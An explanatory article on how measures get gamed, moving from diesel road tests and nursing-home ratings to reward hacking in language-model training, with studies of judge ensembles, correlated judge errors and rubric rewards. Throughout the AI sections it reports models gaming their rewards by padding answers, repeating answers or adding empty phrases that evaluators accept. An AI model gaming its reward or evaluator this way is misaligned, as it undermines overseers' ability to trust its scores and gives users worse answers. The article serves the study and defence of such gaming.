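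Roadside sensors and independent road tests have since found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules than from those that came just before. With a binding figure measured on the road, these emissions fell from several times the limit to near it. The makers' binding figure for fuel use still came from a laboratory, and a substantial gap remained between that figure and fuel use on the road.

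The comparison is not controlled. Volkswagen's scandal brought prosecutions, recalls and public attention at the same time as the road test, and buyers turned away from diesel. Makers also already knew how to clean nitrogen oxides out of exhaust, and many had fitted the equipment but set it to work only part of the time. Using much less fuel is harder and more expensive, so a road limit on carbon dioxide might not have closed that gap as quickly.

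Carmakers often still commission the road test for a new model, although authorities and independent laboratories can repeat it on cars in use. The maker no longer controls the conditions, because traffic, weather and driving vary, and this variation makes it hard for the car's software to detect the test. The tester's independence matters less if the software can detect the test.

### What an independent source can't do

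Independent measures cost money. Inspections are the part of the star rating that nursing homes control least. According to CMS, the federal budget for inspections had not risen since 2015, while complaint investigations had grown by more than 20%. The flat budget, the added investigations and the suspension of inspections during the pandemic left some inspection results more than 45 months old. In July 2025 CMS stopped using the oldest of the three inspections in each home's rating, which changed the stars of about a fifth of homes. The homes' own assessments arrive on time and cost CMS very little, which may be why a rating system tends to collect more of them.

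The people who produce a measure can also have interests in the result. State inspectors differ in skill and strictness, and CMS accompanies them or repeats their work on only 5% of inspections. It recalibrates the inspection stars every month partly so that the rating won't influence how inspectors work. An inspector who knew that one more fault would lower a nursing home's rating by a star might hesitate to record it. A testing company that depends on a car maker for its business faces the same pressure more directly.

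A measure can reward the wrong behaviour even when an outsider records it accurately. Hospital admissions count against a nursing home, and the hospital's bill is a good record of them. A home can lower the number by preventing infections and falls, or by waiting too long to send sick residents to hospital, and the bill will be correct in both cases. An independent source makes it harder to lie about what happened, but a home can still game the measure by changing what happens. Only a further measure of what happened to the residents who stayed in the home could distinguish prevention from delay.

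## Does averaging several AI judges or reward models stop reward hacking?

How much an ensemble of AI judges helps against reward hacking depends on how much of their error the judges share. An ensemble is an obvious defence because adding a judge costs a developer little more than running another model, whereas a regulator who wants an independent check on a nursing home has to pay inspectors or collect hospital bills. But the new judge may have learned from much the same text as the old ones, or from the same people's preferences, and then it will probably make some of the same mistakes.

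### A score that rises while quality falls

Reward hacking often takes the form of *over-optimisation*. As training goes on, the reward keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers rises at first, peaks and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to grade enough answers would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would choose. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

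They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

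where *d* is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the language model would normally give, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. (Technically, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance it is back where it began. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held. Larger reward models and more training comparisons made the fall smaller.

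The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The study used GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting the training objective for answer length, a well-known bias, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation more narrowly, as the falling part of the curve, where a higher training reward strictly lowers the true reward.

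### What averaging removes

A simple model separates the errors that averaging can remove from those it can't. Let judge *j* give an answer the score

*q* + *c* + *uⱼ*,

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *c* is the error that all the judges share, and *uⱼ* is judge *j*'s individual error. Suppose that all three vary from answer to answer, independently of one another and with normal distributions, and that their variances are 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared error and 1 for individual error. The average score of *J* judges then has an error variance of

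0.5 + 1/*J*.

The first term doesn't depend on *J*, so adding judges can't reduce the error variance below 0.5. The variance is 1.5 with one judge and 0.6 with ten.

If the judges' errors were independent, reducing the variance from 1.5 to 0.6 would take 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 judges. So ten of these judges are worth two and a half independent ones. This *effective number* of judges has a general formula,

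*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between two judges' errors, here 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. It can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 3.

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question and we keep the one with the highest average score. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner's will be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, but only part of that lead reflects higher quality. The table shows how much better the chosen answer is expected to be than an average one, and how much its score overstates its quality.

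| Judges | Error variance | Effective number | Quality of the chosen answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.92 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 3 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| One perfect judge | 0 | – | 2.51 | 0 |

Going from one judge to ten raises quality by 0.40 and halves the overstatement. Adding more judges, however many, raises quality by at most another 0.07. A perfect judge would raise it by a further 0.46, and the error the judges share accounts for all of that gap.

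Averaging also makes the winning answer benefit more from the error the judges share. That error adds 0.79 points to the winner's score with one judge and 0.99 with ten. As the judges' individual errors cancel out, the shared error has more influence on which answer wins. Similarly, when the firm in the pay model added copies of a flawed measure, the agent worked more but also cheated more.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

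The variances in this example are invented, but researchers have measured how often real models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture chose the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, so a developer who replaces weak judges with strong ones may also be getting judges whose errors are more alike.

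Shared mistakes bias a judge in favour of the models that make them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it got wrong itself.

Two 2026 papers also found that models make the same mistakes, though how often varies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote gives no way to tell which one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity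 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. These percentages are not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Four pairs is a small sample, but the range suggests that a developer could gain a good deal by measuring how often models share errors before choosing judges.

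In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated the effective number of judges in a real panel. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

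The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one pair. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when those methods could use the correct answers.

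Kohli's sentence pairs included many on which the human annotators had disagreed, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings. But the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of questions and on a task closer to a reward model's, in which the judges picked the better of two answers. On the two other sets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Panels are still useful, because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell which judge is best, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one by accident.

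### Errors that grow under search

In the simple model, quality never falls as the average score rises, but in the experiments it does. When all the variables are normally distributed, each further point of average score brings a fixed amount of quality. In the example this is 0.4 points with one judge, 0.625 with ten and 0.667 as the number of judges grows without limit. A developer who searches harder therefore gains less quality than score, but always gains some. Gao and colleagues proved this for normal noise and concluded that the falls they observed must come from another kind of error.

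They thought the main cause was that optimisation pushes answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, suppose an answer *x* units longer than usual is better by *x* − *x*²/4, because extra detail helps until the answer becomes tiresome. If the answers in the training data are never more than half a unit longer than usual, the gain there is at most 0.44, and a reward model that simply adds *x* to the reward is hardly ever wrong by more than 0.06. Optimisation then makes the answers longer. The true gain peaks at 1 when *x* = 2, and by *x* = 6 the answers are 3 points worse than at the start, although the reward has risen by 6. Averaging ten reward models that learned the same rule from the same data gives the same reward as using one.

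A guarantee about ensembles therefore has to assume something about how errors behave far from the training data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved one for a system that draws *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The expected overstatement is at most

*b* + √(2*v* ln *K*),

where *b* is any amount by which the judges overrate all answers to that question, and *v* is a limit on the variance of their average error. The chosen answer is expected to be worse than the best of the *K* answers by at most 2√(2*v* ln *K*). The overrating *b* drops out of this second limit because it affects every candidate equally.

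Adding judges lowers *v* only until the shared error is all that remains. Searching more answers raises the theorem's limit slowly. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers multiplies the square-root term by only 1.4. The guarantee is also loose. In the worked example, with ten judges and 100 answers, it limits the overstatement to 2.35 points and the loss of quality to 4.70 points, while the true figures are 1.19 and 0.53.

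The theorem's main assumption is that large errors are no more likely than they would be under a normal distribution, with the same limit for every answer in the search. The length example violates this assumption because its error keeps growing as answers move further from ordinary ones. Afrin and Shihab extend the theorem to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the judges stay just as well calibrated whatever the search has already found. They acknowledge that this condition can fail when training changes the language model itself, which is the most important case for reward hacking.

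### Five reward models from one starting point

The first tests of reward-model ensembles were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) copied the gold-model design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained five small reward models on the same comparisons. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, since human raters often disagree at about that rate.

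They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or an *uncertainty-weighted* score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the scores' variance. Suppose the five models would otherwise give an answer the same score, and a trick adds 4 points to the score from each model it fools. With the multiple set at 0.5, the trick changes the combined reward as follows.

| Rule | Fools one of five | Fools three of five | Fools all five |
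|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.8 | +2.4 | +4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Mean less half the variance | −0.5 | +0.5 | +4 |

The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule are more cautious than the mean, and they give little or no reward to a trick that some members score low. None of the rules stops a trick that every member scores highly. The cautious rules also give little or no reward to an unusually good answer if only three of the five reward models score it highly.

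When Coste and colleagues chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules raised final quality by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when some comparisons were mislabelled. The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when some comparisons were mislabelled. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which reduced quality considerably. Ensembles of four and five reward models performed about equally well.

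With noisy labels, the variance between the five members grew about two and a half times when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. Training on the mean evidently moved the model towards answers that some members overrated.

In this design, a gold reward model served as the truth, and the small models learned from its choices. The experiment could therefore detect the small models' errors in copying the gold model, but not the gold model's own errors in measuring what people want. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a smaller study with the same kind of gold model, also reduced the decline, using either three reward models or one reward model with three scoring layers.

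### Five different starting points

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human judgments and varied how much the models had in common. A reward model usually starts as a language model *pretrained* on a large amount of text, which is then *fine-tuned* on people's preferences. The researchers pretrained a model from scratch five times with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each result five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. They could then build ensembles of five whose members differed in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning.

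All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged on answers that optimisation had selected. When one reward model was used to select the highest-scoring answer from a set, others from the same pretraining run also scored that answer highly, while those from different runs scored it significantly lower. Much of a reward model's error apparently comes from pretraining, so five models fine-tuned from the same base model share that error. The pretraining runs also used different samples of text, which may have helped make their errors differ.

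The difference affected the results. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the researchers had the reward models choose among several summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised language model. A larger reward model judged which was better.

| Reward used to choose | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five that differ in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
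| Five that differ in pretraining | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the referee model's scores fell during training most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. But the referee was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was checking. When the researchers replaced it with a language model that had not seen those data, they detected more reward hacking. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that the cautious rules had little advantage over the mean.

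The researchers then looked for changes in the answers that no ensemble had prevented, and found five. An assistant model trained to be helpful came to format about half its answers as lists, compared with only about 8% of answers in the human preference data. Three of the five reward models produced the same rise when used alone, so averaging them did not remove it. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the amount of text they copied from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids errors. The ensembles brought only small gains on that task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model had led to the same simple strategy.

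Recent work still finds declines in gold scores. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several language models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. With a single reward model, one language model's gold score rose early and then collapsed. They propose training several specialised components inside one reward model and then merging them. This generally gave higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models, but the scores still declined after their peak. However, their reward models were weak. On a test of helpfulness, the ensembles identified the answer that people preferred about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study may therefore not be a good guide to the larger reward models that developers use.

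### A crowd of evaluators

Models from different developers should have less in common than five copies of one design. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a mix of evaluators from different developers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. An evaluator model read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", in effect a rubric with one criterion. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". A language model with 4 billion parameters, acting as its own evaluator, went from solving about 30% of the problems to more than 90% without seeing a correct answer.

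With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts think these solutions exploited the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever it reads.

They then averaged the rewards of four evaluators, which were the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the language model had found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. The simple model predicts this result when individual errors cancel and shared ones remain. The experiment used one small language model and one set of problems, and it tested only the average. Taking the minimum reward might have worked better if one of the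 four evaluators had rejected those arguments.

Giving the evaluator the correct answer to some problems before it judged the solutions was far more effective. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator received answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly at 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The logarithm may also help. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99.9% adds 0.05 points, but when an evaluator that has the correct answer gives a wrong solution a 0.01% probability of "Yes", that subtracts 9.2 points, more than 180 times as much.

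### What disagreement between judges reveals

Developers sometimes use disagreement between judges as a warning that an answer may be exploiting one of them. In the simple model, the expected variance of the scores around their average is

(*J* − 1)/*J* × the variance of individual error,

which is 0.9 for ten judges. The shared error does not appear in the formula. If its variance rose from 0.5 to 5, the judges would be far worse guides to quality, but they would disagree exactly as much as before. High disagreement can also be harmless, since the individual errors behind it are the ones that averaging removes.

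Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the judges' scores can reveal the shared error either. Suppose all the judges score an answer one point higher when it is a list. Perhaps lists really are better by a point, or every judge overrates them by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so only evidence from outside the panel can show which is true.

Disagreement between models has also been of limited use for finding individual errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement to decide which pairs of answers people should compare next. The resulting reward models were no better than those trained on pairs chosen at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to error.

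Afrin and Shihab also tested real ensembles on school mathematics problems, where they could check every answer. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and every possible panel from a set of five judges chose among them. Compared with the average single judge, the panel of five chose a correct solution about 3 percentage points more often and overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate rules, including the minimum and uncertainty weighting, chose significantly better solutions than the plain average. The plain average chose a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one. The panel therefore missed most of the possible gain, though correct solutions were rare and hard to find because the language model was very weak at these problems.

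An outside judge also makes errors. If a developer treats one stronger judge as the truth, any random error it makes looks like a mistake shared by the whole panel, because every member differs from it in the same direction. A developer can correct for this by using two outside judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. Afrin and Shihab compared how two outside judges from different model families ranked answers. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, which have no answer key, so the measured size of the panel's errors on those questions depended on which judge they treated as the truth.

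## Do AI rewards with many criteria resist gaming better than a single score?

The judges in an ensemble all answer the same question, such as whether a solution is correct, so averaging them leaves their shared error in place. A rubric asks different questions. For a question about a painkiller, it might ask whether the answer gives the safe dose, warns against drinking alcohol and says when to see a doctor. The usual way to combine the judge model's verdicts on these criteria is a normalised weighted sum:

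*R* = (*w₁g₁* + … + *w_d g_d*) / (*w₁* + … + *w_d*).

Here *g_k* is 1 if the judge finds criterion *k* satisfied and 0 if not, and *w_k* is the criterion's weight. If the three weights are 3, 1 and 1, an answer that gives the right dose and says when to see a doctor but doesn't mention alcohol earns 4/5. A criterion can also name something to avoid, in which case an answer earns the points by avoiding it.

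A rubric is closer to a balanced scorecard than an ensemble is. Each added criterion can cover something the others miss, which is the only way to raise congruity in Budde's model. But no rubric lists everything that matters in an answer, so its value depends on how training affects the qualities it leaves out.

### A reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that pursues an incomplete reward. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's reward covers only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

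If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn a higher reward, so the process would not have settled.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. They reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value of the four attributes rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers reward.

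The loss can be unlimited under certain conditions. The main theorem assumes that total value cannot stay above a given level if any attribute is pushed to an extreme, high or low. Then, for any incomplete reward, total value ends below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

A limited resource with diminishing returns meets this condition. Suppose a worker has four hours a day for four tasks, and the value of each task is the natural logarithm of the hours he spends on it. Increasing the time on a task from half an hour to an hour then adds as much value as increasing it from one hour to two. At first he spends half an hour on each task and idles for the other two hours. He then maximises the total value of the tasks in his reward, cutting the others to a fixed minimum. The table shows the total value of all four tasks. The totals can be negative, because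 the logarithm of less than one hour is negative, so only the differences between them matter.

| Tasks in the reward | Minimum of 6 minutes per task | Minimum of 36 seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (as at the start) | −2.77 | −2.77 |
| Two | −3.32 | −7.83 |
| Three | −1.52 | −3.75 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

Each task added to the reward raises the total. But with the lower minimum, even a reward that covers three of the four tasks leaves the firm worse off than offering no reward. If an hour were worth the same on every task, however long the worker had already spent on it, he could drop three tasks without loss. If his time were unlimited, he would have no reason to cut the tasks the reward omits.

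*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, NeurIPS 2020) proposes two remedies. The reward can also refer to the omitted attributes, for example by penalising large changes to them, or the person can revise the reward as she sees the results. Reviewers were mostly positive, but according to the meta-review, one concern was whether the results apply to current real-world settings. The paper's theorem describes where optimisation eventually leads, not how soon, and a developer can stop training early.

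Adding a criterion can also do harm if it rewards a step towards the goal as though it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can earn anything again. A flawed reward also gives the agent an average of *M*/20 per period for staying at an intermediate step. If reaching the goal and waiting takes 1,000 periods, pursuing the goal earns an average of about *M*/1,000 per period, so the agent earns about 50 times as much by staying at the intermediate step for ever. A rubric that gives points for asking the patient a clarifying question could have a similar fault if asking earns more points than using the reply.

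### Judges that misread and rubrics that omit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested how much of this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a prompt, compares their rewards and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

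They separated two ways the reward can mislead. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. To detect the first, they trained some models with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a better one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the better judge agreed on 92% of both.

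With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. The share of these new credits (by weight) that all three panel members rejected rose over the course of training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, the share was 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, and it didn't grow.

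Results on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, showed the same difference. The model trained with the cheap judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases the criterion required several things and the answer had only some of them. In 35% the judge credited something the answer implied but didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the broad topic. The better judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests the two judges have the same weaknesses.

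A developer without a panel can still detect some gaming. The researchers showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric rewards. With the cheap judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, at about the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

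The more serious problem appeared in medicine, even with the better judge. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it, so the two methods favoured opposite models on at least 64% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness.

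The rubrics' weighting may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Answers grew longer and included more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

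This resembles the omitted-attribute theorem. The model seems to face no resource limit because it can always make an answer longer, but the reader's attention is limited and the rubric gives almost no weight to saving it. The evidence on the cause is only correlational, since nobody trained a model on the same rubrics with more weight on errors and padding. The study also used one training run per condition, and its final verdicts came from AI judges, which may share preferences that people don't have.

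Better judging still helped. Overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the better one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in science with the better judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

### Criteria that make up for one another

A weighted sum of criteria also lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) examined this effect mainly in medicine, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

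The researchers scored each model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the usual score, based on criteria written for each case. *Appropriateness* is based on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on for judging whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. After training on a weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

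The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again to see what raised or lowered the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed it by about one point. A model could therefore omit its most important recommendation, name an extra item and still get a higher score.

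The remedy, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets all its criteria. If *p_i* is the chance that the answer meets criterion *i*, and these chances are independent, the reward for raising *p_i* is proportional to

(the group's total weight) × (the product of the other criteria's chances).

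Suppose a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each. If the other two each have a 10% chance of being met, meeting the third adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the weighted total, instead of the 1 it would add under a plain sum. If they each have a 90% chance, it adds 2.43. Points are therefore hard to collect one criterion at a time, and completing a nearly finished stage adds many. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

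The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with no rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
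| One group containing every criterion | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered a little more. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. In medicine, a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, so grouping isn't the only way to limit compensation. In science, where criteria asked for full derivations, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2.

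The study attributes the damage mainly to the sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. The version with a single group best tests the two explanations against each other. It doesn't let success on one criterion make up for failure on another, yet it did no better on appropriateness than ProRubric and remained 17 points below the original model. That suggests that omissions matter too, though the all-or-nothing reward may have taught the model less, since about two-thirds of the sets of answers compared in training received identical rewards.

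ProRubric improves on a bad reward, but it isn't clear that the model it trains is better overall than the original model. The trained model's medical answers still averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 before training, and two AI judges that compared the answers without a rubric disagreed on which model was better. A model trained to imitate good written answers, with no reward, scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the original model, and its coverage was about as high as ProRubric's. But it lost about 5 points on two tests with answer keys.

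Whether a weighted sum does harm also depends on the task. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't fully explain the gain in writing.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that removes a random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step, keeps at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. The criteria themselves and the way they are summed stay the same. Every answer to a prompt in that step is scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between answers stays fair.

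Yang and colleagues show that dropout, like the random weights in Ball's model, leaves the average incentive unchanged and only adds noise. If training drops each criterion with probability *f*, every answer's expected lead is multiplied by 1 − *f*, and GRPO then rescales it. Suppose one answer leads by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by a quarter of a point on each of four. With *f* = 1/2, both have an expected lead of half a point, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The model should therefore learn more slowly from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

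They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded the models on separate tests. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

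| Model size (parameters) | Medical: none | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: none | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the late score in these runs, but most of the gains were modest. Peak scores were about the same with and without it, so the benefit came from slower decline. In science, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who could afford the stronger judge might get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. The gap remained when some runs were extended to two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the same decline by a few hundred steps.

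Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, and a trick that satisfies one will usually satisfy the other. If each of two duplicates has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together, so that both disappear half the time, improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every size.

Dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical runs gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover the question. A method that gave extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored lower still, at 27.0% against 28.2% with no change. The researchers think this method put more pressure on the criteria that the model was already learning to game. Dropout can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions, because that quality is missing from every random selection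 too.

### Repairing the rubric

Two papers from October 2026 change the criteria themselves. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the dropout researchers, look for gaps in the rubric before training begins. One AI model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is seriously flawed. A second model confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric until the bad answer no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

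In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer could get full marks even if it placed the city in Asia, so the revised rubric added a check for other factual errors. On nine sets of paired answers where the better one was known, scoring with rubrics that a model wrote directly identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the revised rubrics and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. On one of the test suites, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement there came almost entirely from better criteria.

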